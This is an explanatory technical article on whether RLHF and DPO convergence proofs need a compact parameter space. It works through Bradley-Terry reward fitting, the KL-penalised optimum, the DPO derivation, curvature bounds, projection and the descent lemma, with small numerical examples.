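# Do RLHF and DPO need a compact parameter space to converge? What bounded gradients and KL regularisation guarantee

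## What do RLHF and DPO optimise, and what can "convergence" mean?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually adjust those probabilities using human judgements. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they pick. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this in two stages. It first fits a reward model, which scores responses, to the human comparisons, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from its starting probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons in a single stage.

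Many convergence proofs for RLHF and DPO assume that the model's parameters stay inside a closed, bounded region, but neither objective forces them to. Whether the assumption is essential depends on the optimisation problem being studied and on what "converge" means in the theorem.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Each item of data is a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The usual statistical account of such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r*(x, y) and that people choose according to the difference:

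P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. No finite gap gives 100%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant shift for each prompt.

The first optimisation problem is to choose the reward model's parameters φ so that the observed choices are as probable as possible. That means minimising the logistic loss

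L_R(φ) = −average of log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)).

### The KL-penalised objective and its optimum

In the second problem the reward r is fixed and the policy varies. "Policy" here just means the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, written π_θ for parameters θ. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, normally the one that training starts from. RLHF maximises

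J(π_θ) = average reward of responses drawn from π_θ − β · KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the trained policy π_θ. It is zero only when the two policies agree. This is the "reverse" KL; the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), averages over responses drawn from the reference policy π_ref instead. The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from π_ref.

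This problem has an exact solution if π may be any distribution at all. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum over responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and putting that into J gives

J(π) = β · average of log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. If two responses are equally likely under π_ref and have rewards 1 and 0, π* assigns the better response a probability of 73% at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 0.1.

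The same formula shows that a policy falls short of the best attainable objective by exactly β · KL(π‖π*). However, the formula describes distributions, and a network with parameters θ may be unable to represent π*. Computing π* directly is also impractical, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues note that practitioners have typically used reinforcement learning to maximise J instead.

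### Deriving DPO

DPO, the third problem, comes from reading the closed form backwards. If π* is optimal for the hidden reward, then r*(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Subtract this expression for y_l from the one for y_w. Both contain the same Z(x), which cancels, and the Bradley-Terry probability becomes a function of policies alone. Put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and fit it by maximum likelihood:

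L_DPO(θ) = −average of log σ(β · m(θ)),

m(θ) = log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The margin m measures how much more strongly the policy favours the preferred response than the reference policy does. At π_θ = π_ref, every margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss contains no KL term and no average over the policy's own responses, and β only scales the margin.

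The extent to which this makes the two methods equivalent is disputed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation tacitly requires π* to give the preferred response the higher probability. By the closed form, the log-odds of y_w against y_l under π* equal those under π_ref plus the reward gap divided by β. If π_ref gives y_w a much lower probability than y_l, y_w can therefore remain the less probable response under π*. But the cancellation above is an identity for any reference policy with positive probabilities, whichever response is more probable under π*. Their condition seems to bear on whether π* is a desirable policy, not on whether the algebra is valid.

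### The log-linear case

Most theorems concern a simplified policy. A log-linear policy gives each prompt and response a fixed vector of features ψ(x, y) and sets π_θ(y|x) proportional to exp(⟨θ, ψ(x, y)⟩), where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The normalising sum cancels from the log-odds of two responses, so, in the notation of Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, comparison i enters only through

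v_i = ψ(x_i, y_w) − ψ(x_i, y_l) and b_i = log(π_ref(y_w|x_i)/π_ref(y_l|x_i)).

The DPO loss is then the average of log(1 + e^(−z_i)), where z_i = β(⟨θ, v_i⟩ − b_i). This is logistic regression on feature differences, with an offset from the reference policy. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as logistic regression with one extra dimension for the offset, though the printed formula omits the offset's factor of β. If the reference policy is also log-linear, with parameters θ_ref, the offset shifts the origin, giving z_i = β⟨θ − θ_ref, v_i⟩.

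A reward model that is linear in fixed features leads to the same regression without an offset. Under these simplifications, the first and third problems are both convex and mathematically nearly the same. In the second problem, J is concave in the probabilities but generally not in θ, because the probabilities are computed from θ through a softmax (the exponentiate-and-normalise step). For DPO with a real network as the policy, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) derives an additional remainder term in the matrix of second derivatives and finds the loss non-convex in general.

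One tiny instance will be useful. Take a single prompt with two responses whose features are 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy, β = 1, and one comparison, which the first response wins. The policy gives that response probability σ(θ), and the DPO loss is

f(θ) = log(1 + e^(−θ)).

### The conditions that proofs use

In finite dimensions, a set of parameters is *compact* if it is closed and bounded. The interval [−5, 5] is compact, but (−5, 5) is not because it lacks its endpoints, and [0, ∞) is not because it is unbounded. A continuous function on a non-empty compact set always attains its minimum. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), a DPO variant that guards against uncertain preferences, uses this result to show that a minimiser exists, and uses strong convexity (curvature bounded away from zero) to show that it is unique. The function f attains its minimum on [−5, 5] at θ = 5, with value 0.0067, but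 has no minimum on the whole real line.

*Bounded iterates* is a weaker property. A training run has it if the parameters it visits stay within some finite radius, whether or not anything forces them to. Gradient descent on θ²/2 from θ = 8 with step size 0.5 visits 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, and never leaves [−8, 8]. With step size 3, it visits 8, −16, 32 and so on, and diverges. Yang, Xu and Lai assume that every iterate stays within a radius R of θ_ref, and they motivate this assumption by the starting point, the finite length of training and norm control.

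A loss is *coercive* if it grows without limit as the parameters go to infinity in any direction. For example, θ² is coercive, but f is not, because it falls towards 0 as θ increases. Adding the same comparison with the opposite label gives the total loss log(1 + e^(−θ)) + log(1 + e^θ), which is coercive and has its minimum at θ = 0. Coercivity can replace an imposed boundary because, if the loss is also continuous, the set of parameters with loss at or below a given level is compact. *Acceleration of Generalized Conditional Gradient Methods* (2026) uses this step in a general optimisation setting. An algorithm that never raises such a loss stays in the compact set defined by its starting loss.

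Two further conditions concern the gradient and are easily confused. A function is *L-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. It has a *bounded gradient* if the gradient's norm never exceeds some constant G. The function θ² is 2-smooth, but its gradient 2θ is unbounded. A function whose derivative is sin(θ²) has a bounded gradient but is not L-smooth for any L, because the derivative stays between −1 and 1 but oscillates ever faster as |θ| grows. The function f satisfies both conditions on the entire line, with G = 1 and L = 1/4.

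They also hold for log-linear DPO in general. If features have norm at most 1, each v_i has norm at most 2, and differentiating the loss gives G = 2β and L = β² for every θ, however large. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adopts the log-linear form because bounded features yield explicit constants, whereas a general policy would need smoothness as a separate assumption.

A *stationary point* is a parameter value at which the gradient is zero. Both θ² and θ³ have a stationary point at 0, but it is a minimum only for θ². The function f has no stationary point. Its constrained minimum on [−5, 5] is at 5, where the slope is negative, so it is not a stationary point.

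### Five claims under one name

Papers on RLHF and DPO use "convergence" for at least five different claims. Write θ_t for the parameters after t training steps.

1. The gradient at θ_t tends to zero.
2. The loss at θ_t tends to its infimum, the greatest lower bound of its values. (For J, which training maximises, read supremum.)
3. The parameters θ_t tend to a point.
4. The policy π_θt tends to a distribution.
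5. The estimate tends to the truth as the number of comparisons n grows.

Not all of these claims hold for f. Gradient descent from θ = 0 with step size 1 reaches about θ = 6.9 after a thousand steps, where the loss and the size of the gradient are both about 0.001. After a million steps, θ is about 13.8 and both are about one in a million. So claims 1 and 2 hold. Claim 3 fails because θ_t grows roughly like log t and has no limit, but claim 4 still holds because the probability σ(θ_t) of the preferred response tends to 1.

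The same pattern occurs in more than one dimension. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, prove separate theorems for the loss and for the parameters. With constant step sizes, the loss comes within order (log t)²/t of its infimum on any finite dataset. But if some direction ranks all the data correctly, the infimum is 0, no finite parameter attains it, and the norm of θ_t grows in proportion to log t. The direction θ_t/‖θ_t‖ still converges in that case, as *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) showed. The section on whether DPO has a finite solution covers how often preference data are like this.

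Claim 1 is weaker than claim 2 whenever the loss is non-convex. If a loss has two valleys of unequal depth and a run starts in the shallower one, the gradient can go to zero while the loss stays well above its infimum. A vanishing gradient therefore doesn't show that the loss is near its infimum for a neural policy, or for the policy stage of RLHF even when the policy is log-linear.

Claim 4 follows from claim 3 when probabilities depend continuously on θ. The converse fails, as f shows. It can also fail when θ is a table with one entry per response, because adding the same number to every entry leaves the policy unchanged. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) rules this out by requiring the entries to sum to zero, and then finds that tabular DPO has a single optimal policy, though there is generally no formula for it. In the policy stage of RLHF, claims 2 and 4 are closely linked because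 J falls short of its value at π* by β · KL(π‖π*). If the parametrised policies can come arbitrarily close to π*, pushing J to its supremum therefore forces the policy to π*, however large θ becomes.

Some theorems give a qualified version of claims 3 or 4. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) concerns the current iterate rather than a running average of past ones. For parametrised policies, it guarantees that the error shrinks geometrically to a residual level, assuming that log-probabilities change at a bounded rate as the parameters move.

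Claim 5 is statistical and may not involve the number of training steps. *TPO* (2026), a version of DPO built to withstand shifts in the data, has a "finite-sample convergence" theorem that bounds the distance between the fitted and target parameters. The bound shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but its denominator contains a curvature factor e^M/(1 + e^M)², where M = 4βB if features have norm at most 1, and B is the radius of the permitted parameter set. At β = 0.1, this factor is 0.018 for B = 10 and about 2 × 10^(−9) for B = 50, so a larger B makes the bound looser.

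An estimate can also converge to the true value as the dataset grows, yet be infinite on particular datasets. Suppose the true reward gap in the two-response example is 1, and n people compare the same pair. The DPO estimate is infinite if they all agree, which has a 21% chance of happening with five people and a 0.2% chance with twenty. The chance keeps shrinking as n grows but never reaches zero.

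Nika and colleagues separate statistical error from optimisation error in a single analysis. They first assume an oracle that solves each problem exactly, and obtain an error for DPO that falls like d/(βn), where d is the number of policy parameters. Without the oracle, there is a second error, which falls with the number of training steps t like (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t. To prove this second result, they project the parameters back into a ball after every gradient descent step, for both the reward model and DPO. They use no projection for the policy stage and remark that none is needed.

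So the same authors assume a compact set for two of the three problems but not for the third. Saying that a claim *requires* a compact set should mean that, with the other assumptions held fixed, the claim is true when θ must stay in a compact set and false in at least one case when θ may range over the whole space. A published proof that assumes a compact set is not enough to show this. Restricting θ can also change the target, since the lowest loss inside a ball can be higher than the infimum over all parameters. The question is then for which of the three problems (fitting the reward model, optimising the policy under a KL penalty, and DPO) and for which of the five claims a compact parameter set is required.

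## What work does compactness do in a convergence proof?

A compact parameter set can serve four purposes in a proof. It can ensure that a minimiser exists, bound quantities that vary with θ by constants, ensure that a sequence of iterates has a limit point, and keep a class of models small enough for a statistical bound. Many theorems need only one or two of these, and how much a larger set weakens a theorem depends on which ones it needs.

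### A minimum that exists

Compactness ensures that a continuous loss attains its infimum. If a sequence of parameters in a compact set has losses approaching the infimum, some subsequence converges to a point θ̂ in the set, and continuity makes the loss at θ̂ equal to the infimum. This argument fails on the whole real line. For the two-response loss f(θ) = log(1 + e^(−θ)), the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has losses approaching the infimum, 0, but no convergent subsequence.

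Statistical papers often have to establish that a minimiser exists before they can state a theorem. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) defines its estimate as a minimiser of the negative log-likelihood over a bounded set. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* defines the DPO estimate as a minimiser over a convex, compact Θ. Its error bound averages the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) along the straight line from the true parameter θ* to the estimate θ̂. If the data are separable and θ is unconstrained, θ̂ does not exist, so the line has no endpoint.

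A minimiser can exist without being unique. The expected loss of a nonlinear model could have several minimisers, so *Which Pairs to Compare* separately assumes that it has only one. Existence also does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the minimiser.

### Constants that hold everywhere

A continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum and minimum. If the gradient and Hessian of the loss are continuous, their norms therefore have maximums on the set, which give a gradient bound G and a smoothness constant L. If the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue is positive everywhere on the set, its minimum μ is also positive, and the loss is μ-strongly convex when the set is convex.

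For neural policies, compactness can provide all three constants, including the smoothness that *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* would have to assume separately. On the whole parameter space, smoothness can fail even for a very small network. If we replace θ in f with a product ab of two weights, as in a network with two linear layers, then at a = 0 the first and second derivatives with respect to a are −b/2 and b²/4. Both are unbounded as b varies, but restricting both weights to [−B, B] restores the bounds.

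For the ordinary log-linear DPO loss, bounded features already fix G and L for every θ, so compactness adds only the lower bound on curvature. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites bounded parameters as well as bounded features when it proves smoothness for a DPO variant that allows for wrong labels.

Yang, Xu and Lai work this out in full. Comparison i has loss −log σ(z_i), where z_i = β(⟨θ, v_i⟩ − b_i). Differentiating once and then again gives

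∇ℓ_i(θ) = −β(1 − σ(z_i)) v_i,

∇²ℓ_i(θ) = β² σ(z_i)(1 − σ(z_i)) v_i v_iᵀ.

A single comparison curves the loss only along its own feature difference v_i, but an average over many comparisons can curve it in every direction. Let Σ be the average of v_i v_iᵀ and λ_min its smallest eigenvalue on the subspace in which training moves, which Yang, Xu and Lai assume to be positive. On a ball of radius R around θ_ref, the factor σ(z_i)(1 − σ(z_i)) has a positive minimum c(R), because the ball is compact and the dataset is finite. The curvature in every trained direction is therefore at least

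μ = β² · c(R) · λ_min.

With a log-linear reference policy, z_i = β⟨θ − θ_ref, v_i⟩, so the largest |z_i| on the ball is Z = βR · max‖v_i‖. The minimum is therefore c(R) = σ(Z)(1 − σ(Z)), which is close to e^(−Z) for large Z.

Strong convexity then gives a convergence rate. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) applies the standard argument to DPO: θ_(t+1) − θ* = (I − ηH_t)(θ_t − θ*), where η is the step size, θ* is now the minimiser, and H_t is the Hessian averaged along the segment from θ* to θ_t. If the eigenvalues of H_t lie between μ and L and η ≤ 1/L, each step multiplies the distance to θ* by at most 1 − ημ.

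The table shows how this guarantee changes as the radius grows, in one dimension with β = 1, ‖v‖ = 1, step size 1 and a minimiser inside the ball.

| Largest z on the ball | σ(z) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | Steps that guarantee a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 11 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 350 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4.5 × 10^(−5) | 51,000 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 2.1 × 10^(−9) | 1.1 billion |

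The bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the radius. At β = 0.1 and max‖v_i‖ = 2, radii of 50 and 100 correspond to z = 10 and z = 20, so going from the smaller radius to the larger multiplies the bound by about 22,000. The bound covers the worst case over the ball, so a run that stays near the centre may converge much faster.

A radius that seems large enough to describe people's preferences can therefore still weaken the bound a proof gives. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, study how to find the best k of n items by choosing which pairs to compare. They bound each item's utility by R, which they regard as mainly a proof tool, and point out that under the Bradley-Terry model R = 5 already allows a win probability of 0.99995. But that probability corresponds to a utility gap of 10, where the curvature factor is about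 5,500 times smaller than its maximum of 1/4. This has little effect on their main theorem, because the theorem concerns the limit of ever smaller error probabilities and its leading term does not contain the curvature constant. Such a small curvature factor would weaken a bound on the number of training steps more.

If the parameters aren't confined to a ball, the curvature of the loss has no positive lower bound. Yang, Xu and Lai point out that σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) tends to 0 along separable directions, but the curvature along any direction u tends to 0 even when the data aren't separable. Moving further along u sends z_i to plus or minus infinity for every comparison with ⟨u, v_i⟩ ≠ 0, and the other comparisons contribute no curvature along u. Log-linear DPO is therefore never strongly convex on the whole space, even when it has a unique minimiser. For example, the loss log(1 + e^(−θ)) + log(1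 + e^θ) has its minimum at 0, but its curvature tends to 0 as θ grows.

Curvature can also come from a penalty. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the DPO loss, which raises the curvature by λ everywhere without restricting θ to a ball. But the penalty also changes the minimiser. Adding 0.001 · θ²/2 to f puts the minimum at about θ = 5.2, where the preferred response has a probability of 99.5%, whereas minimising f alone pushes that probability towards 1.

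### Clean and label-flipped training

Yang, Xu and Lai want the curvature bound so that they can compare two training runs. The first is ordinary DPO on the correct labels. In the second, an attacker has flipped up to K labels, and the developer has discarded the K comparisons with the largest β‖v_i‖ to limit the damage.

The discarding rule is based on how much a flip changes the gradient, which doesn't depend on θ. Flipping comparison i changes the signs of v_i and z_i, so its gradient goes from β(σ(z_i) − 1)v_i to βσ(z_i)v_i. The difference is βv_i, so the developer can compute before training how much harm each flip could do. The attack and the discarding together change the full gradient by at most some constant B.

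Start both runs at the same point and let D_t be the distance between them after t steps. If both stay in the ball, then

D_(t+1) ≤ (1 − ημ)D_t + ηB.

The first term is there because a gradient step on a strongly convex loss brings two points closer together, and the second is the new discrepancy that each step can add. Repeating the inequality gives

D_T ≤ (B/μ)(1 − (1 − ημ)^T) ≤ B/μ.

The last bound is uniform in time, since T doesn't appear in it. It also bounds the KL divergence between the two policies, which is at most half the squared distance between their parameters when the features have norm at most 1.

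Earlier work on stability shows the same pattern. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) compares two runs of stochastic gradient descent, each T steps long, on datasets that differ in one of n examples. For convex, smooth losses with bounded gradients, the bound on the expected distance between the runs grows in proportion to T/n, but under strong convexity the stability bound does not grow with T. For full-batch gradient descent on strongly convex losses, *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) gives a stability bound that rises with T towards a ceiling.

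However, the assumption that both runs stay in a ball of radius R already gives a time-uniform bound, since no two points of the ball are more than 2R apart. The theorem improves on this bound only when B/μ is below 2R. The paper's main experiment has 160,000 comparisons with 48,000 flips, 384-dimensional features and β = 1. If every v_i has norm 1 and training can move in all 384 directions, the paper's computable bound on B is about 1.03. The eigenvalues of Σ average 1/384, so μ is at most 0.00065 even with the largest possible curvature factor, and B/μ is at least 1,580. This would be below 2R only for R above 790, but there the curvature factor is around e^(−790), which makes B/μ far larger. With so many flips, the theorem's bound seems to be weaker than the one its own assumption gives. The theorem is more useful for small attacks, because B shrinks as the number of flips falls while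 2R stays the same.

Without curvature, the recursion weakens to D_(t+1) ≤ D_t + ηB, which allows the gap to reach ηTB after T steps. Yang, Xu and Lai's Proposition B.2 shows that convexity and smoothness alone cannot rule out this linear growth. Its example sets F(θ) = 0 for every θ and adds a constant vector b to the attacked run's gradient. The clean run never moves and the attacked run moves by −ηb at every step, so the gap after T steps is exactly ηT‖b‖.

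The proposition is correct, but it is not about DPO. The attacked run in its example minimises ⟨b, θ⟩, which is unbounded below, whereas a DPO loss is never negative. In the two-response, single-comparison instance, clean training moves θ upwards and training on the flipped label moves it downwards at the same speed. With no defence, the gap between the two runs after T steps grows like 2 log T, reaching about 13.8 after a thousand steps and 27.6 after a million. No time-uniform bound can therefore hold, and the two policies approach probability 1 on opposite responses. But this growth is far slower than the bound of T that the weaker recursion gives.

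### Limit points for the iterates

Convergence proofs use compactness to get from a statement about gradients to one about parameters. Suppose the gradient at θ_t tends to zero and the iterates stay in a compact set. Every bounded sequence in finite dimensions has a convergent subsequence, so the iterates have at least one limit point. By continuity, the gradient is zero at every limit point, so each one is stationary. When gradient descent is run on f, the gradient tends to zero but the iterates don't stay in a compact set, and they have no limit point.

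Even in a compact set, the whole sequence may not converge, because it can keep moving between several limit points. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) proves this weaker kind of result for reinforcement learning with two interacting sets of parameters. It assumes that the parameters lie in compact sets or that the algorithm projects them back, that the gradient noise has bounded variance, and that the step sizes η_t have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as 1/t does. Because the sum of squares is finite, the accumulated noise settles down and the iterates come to follow a differential equation in which the parameters move continuously along their gradients. But the iterates can still travel any distance, since the step sizes have an infinite sum, so the proof needs a separate assumption to keep them bounded.

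By the theorem, the iterates converge to an "internally chain transitive set" of the differential equation. Roughly, this is a set in which one can get from any point to any other by following the equation for long stretches, with arbitrarily small jumps in between. A stationary point is such a set, but so is a closed orbit, which two interacting learners can follow indefinitely.

### Error bounds over a whole class

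The fourth use of compactness is to show that the average loss on n comparisons is close to the expected loss for all permitted θ at once. For a fixed θ, the average approaches the expected loss as n grows, but this isn't enough because the fitted θ depends on the data. One standard proof covers a ball of radius R in d dimensions with at most (1 + 2R/ε)^d smaller balls of radius ε, applies a concentration inequality at each centre, and uses the gradient bound to extend the result to the points in between. The proof requires the number of small balls, called the covering number, to be finite and the loss at the centres to be bounded.

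*LatentCP-DPO* obtains the second ingredient by bounding the scores. If absolute score differences never exceed B, the Bradley-Terry loss is at most log(1 + e^B), which is only slightly more than B when B is large. For a reward model that is linear in features of norm at most 1, restricting the parameters φ to norm at most B also keeps every reward between −B and B, so the reward used in the policy stage is bounded.

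In the two-response example, restricting θ to [−R, R] makes the observed average loss converge uniformly to the expected loss. Suppose the first response wins with true probability p and in a fraction p̂ of the data. The observed average loss minus the expected loss is then (p − p̂)θ. This difference is unbounded over the whole line unless p̂ equals p, but on [−R, R] its size is at most |p − p̂| · R, which shrinks as data accumulate. Goldberger and Rudi also use a bounded set to make the likelihood converge uniformly in their proof that their algorithm stops in time.

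Increasing R does far less harm here than in the curvature bound, since doubling R only doubles the error in the example. Some optimisation bounds depend on R just as mildly. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains a DPO policy for the worst-off of several groups. For the log-linear loss, it uses only convexity and a gradient bound, and its error bound has the size of the parameter set as a factor. The exponential dependence on R returns when a theorem uses a small excess loss to show that the error in θ is small, because that step divides by the curvature bound μ.

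### Enforced, assumed or proved

When a proof takes Θ to be compact, either the algorithm keeps θ in Θ or the proof assumes that θ stays there. The algorithms of Nika and colleagues keep θ in Θ by *projection*, which replaces θ with the nearest point of Θ after each update. Yang, Xu and Lai instead run ordinary gradient descent and assume that it stays in a ball. This leaves the algorithm unchanged, but the theorem then applies only to runs that satisfy the assumption.

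Any finite training run stays within some radius, but that radius may depend on the run's length T. This weakens one of the reasons given for assuming compactness, that training is finite. In the two-response instance, θ_T is about log T, and the curvature factor μ at that distance is about 1/T. The bound B/μ is then about BT, which is the linear growth that the assumption was meant to exclude. A bound that is uniform in time therefore needs a radius that does not depend on T.

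Sometimes a proof can show that the iterates stay bounded. Suppose a convex, L-smooth loss has a finite minimiser θ*. Yang, Xu and Lai show in a lemma that a gradient step with step size η ≤ 2/L never moves two points further apart. A step from θ* stays there because the gradient is zero, so the distance from θ_t to θ* never increases, and every iterate stays in a ball around θ* whose radius is the starting distance. For log-linear DPO with λ_min > 0, the curvature in that ball has a positive lower bound, so gradient descent converges at a linear rate without an imposed boundary. *Meta-Learning Preferences* assumes that the starting point of its baseline DPO run and the optimum both lie within B_θ of the origin. By this argument, all later iterates would lie within 3B_θ of the origin. If the loss is coercive, showing that it decreases along the run can also prove boundedness, without convexity.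 All of these arguments need a finite minimiser, and whether one exists depends on the data.

### What projection changes

Projecting onto a convex set barely affects the rest of a convergence proof. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019) relies on the fact that such a projection never moves two points further apart. A gradient step followed by a projection therefore contracts distances at least as much as the gradient step alone, so the linear rate still holds.

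Projection can make the parameters converge to a point where the gradient is not zero. On [−5, 5], the minimum of f is at the boundary, θ = 5, which is not a stationary point. Projected gradient descent from θ = 0 with step size 1 reaches it after about 150 steps and stays there, because each further gradient step adds 0.0067 and the projection removes it. The preferred response ends with probability 99.3%, not 100%. Projection therefore makes claim 3 true (the parameters converge) but claim 1 false (the gradient vanishes). Claim 2 (the loss reaches its infimum) also becomes false, unless it refers to the lowest loss inside the interval.

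At a boundary solution θ̂ of a convex set, the condition that replaces a zero gradient is

⟨∇L(θ̂), θ − θ̂⟩ ≥ 0 for every θ in the set,

which says that no permitted direction lowers the loss to first order. For a statistical proof this is often enough. The line argument in *Which Pairs to Compare* needs only the case θ = θ*, so its estimate may lie on the boundary. It is not enough for a theorem that promises a stationary point of the original loss.

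This difficulty arises in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' analysis of their DPO variant, which adds a margin to the loss. They assume smoothness and a bounded parameter domain, remark that projection or weight clipping can enforce the bound, and conclude that gradient descent converges to a stationary point. If the algorithm does project, it may stop at a boundary point where the gradient isn't zero. If it doesn't, the remark doesn't show that the iterates stay bounded. They would need to prove that the iterates never reach the boundary, or else claim only the weaker condition above.

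A boundary solution can also mislead about the data. If everyone who compares the two responses agrees, the estimate restricted to [−R, R] is R or −R, so its size depends on the analyst's choice of R, not on how strongly anyone prefers a response. Goldberger and Rudi assume that the true parameter lies strictly inside their set. With enough data on every relevant comparison, a consistent estimate will lie inside it too, but on a small dataset the estimate can still fall on the boundary.

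## What can be proved without compactness?

Gradient descent on a smooth loss that is bounded below drives the gradient to zero, no matter how far the parameters move. The short proof shows which assumptions the result needs.

### The descent lemma

Write F for a general loss, and keep f for the two-response loss log(1 + e^(−θ)). If F is L-smooth, then for every θ and every displacement d,

F(θ + d) ≤ F(θ) + ⟨∇F(θ), d⟩ + (L/2)‖d‖².

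This inequality is the descent lemma. To prove it, we write the change in F from θ to θ + d as the integral of ⟨∇F(θ + ud), d⟩ over u from 0 to 1. By smoothness, ∇F(θ + ud) differs from ∇F(θ) by at most Lu‖d‖, so replacing it with ∇F(θ) changes the integrand by at most Lu‖d‖², which integrates to L‖d‖²/2.

A gradient step with step size 1/L has d = −∇F(θ_t)/L, and the lemma becomes

F(θ_(t+1)) ≤ F(θ_t) − ‖∇F(θ_t)‖²/(2L).

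Now add this up over T steps. The total decrease in the loss cannot exceed F(θ_0) − inf F, so the squared gradients at θ_0, …, θ_(T−1) sum to at most 2L(F(θ_0) − inf F). The smallest of them is no larger than their average:

min ‖∇F(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2L(F(θ_0) − inf F)/T.

The sum stays below the same constant however long the run is, so the gradient tends to zero along the whole sequence, which is claim 1. The proof uses smoothness and a loss bounded below, and it needs both. For example, F(θ) = −θ is smooth but unbounded below, and its gradient never shrinks. The proof does not use a compact set, a bounded gradient or a minimum that the loss attains.

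This also bounds the gradient along the run. One step cannot take the loss below its infimum, so ‖∇F(θ)‖² ≤ 2L(F(θ) − inf F) at every θ. Khaled and Richtárik (2020) use this inequality repeatedly in *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World*. Since the loss never rises, no gradient in the run can exceed √(2L(F(θ_0) − inf F)). For example, the gradient of θ² is unbounded over the whole line, but its magnitude never exceeds 6 in a run from θ = 3.

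### One DPO pair

For a single comparison with its margin m as the parameter and β = 0.1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−0.1m)). Its second derivative is at most L = β²/4 = 0.0025, so the step size 1/L is 400. Training starts at the reference policy, where m = 0 and the loss is log 2.

| Steps T | Bound on the smallest gradient | Gradient after T steps | Margin after T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.0022 | 38 |
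| 100 | 0.0059 | 0.00024 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 0.000025 | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000059 | 0.000000025 | 152 |

After a thousand steps, the bound is about 75 times the size of the actual gradient. The bound falls like 1/√T, whereas the gradient falls like 1/T. The bound is loose for this loss, but *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) cites a result by Cartis and colleagues that gradient descent cannot do better in general.

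The margin is roughly 10 · log(4T), so it grows by about 23 with every tenfold increase in T. At a margin of 83, training has multiplied the policy's odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by e^83, or about 10^36. A stopping rule based on the gradient would end this run at a margin that depends mostly on the chosen threshold.

### Noisy gradients

Real training estimates the gradient from a small batch of comparisons. Ghadimi and Lan assume that the estimate is correct on average and that its variance is at most s². With a noisy step in the descent lemma, the term linear in the noise averages to zero, but the quadratic term can add up to Lη²s²/2 to the expected loss at every step. A fixed step size η would leave a fixed error, so they make η smaller when the planned number of steps T is larger. Write ε_T for the noiseless bound 2L(F(θ_0) − inf F)/T. With the best constant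 step size, their result rearranges to

E‖∇F(θ_R)‖² ≤ ε_T + 2s√ε_T,

where R is one of the T steps, picked uniformly at random. They return a random iterate because finding the one with the smallest gradient would mean estimating the gradient at all of them.

For log-linear DPO, every quantity in this bound is known in advance. If features have norm at most 1 and β = 0.1, then L is at most 0.01, and a single comparison's gradient has norm at most 0.2, so s is at most 0.2. After a million steps from the reference policy, each using one comparison, the bound on the expected squared gradient is 4.7 × 10^(−5). Without noise it would be 1.4 × 10^(−8). The noise term falls like 1/√T, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

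A result about the average over runs doesn't rule out a bad run. To reduce the probability of failure to 1%, Ghadimi and Lan would run the procedure eight times, make a new estimate of the gradient at each output, and keep the output with the smallest estimated gradient.

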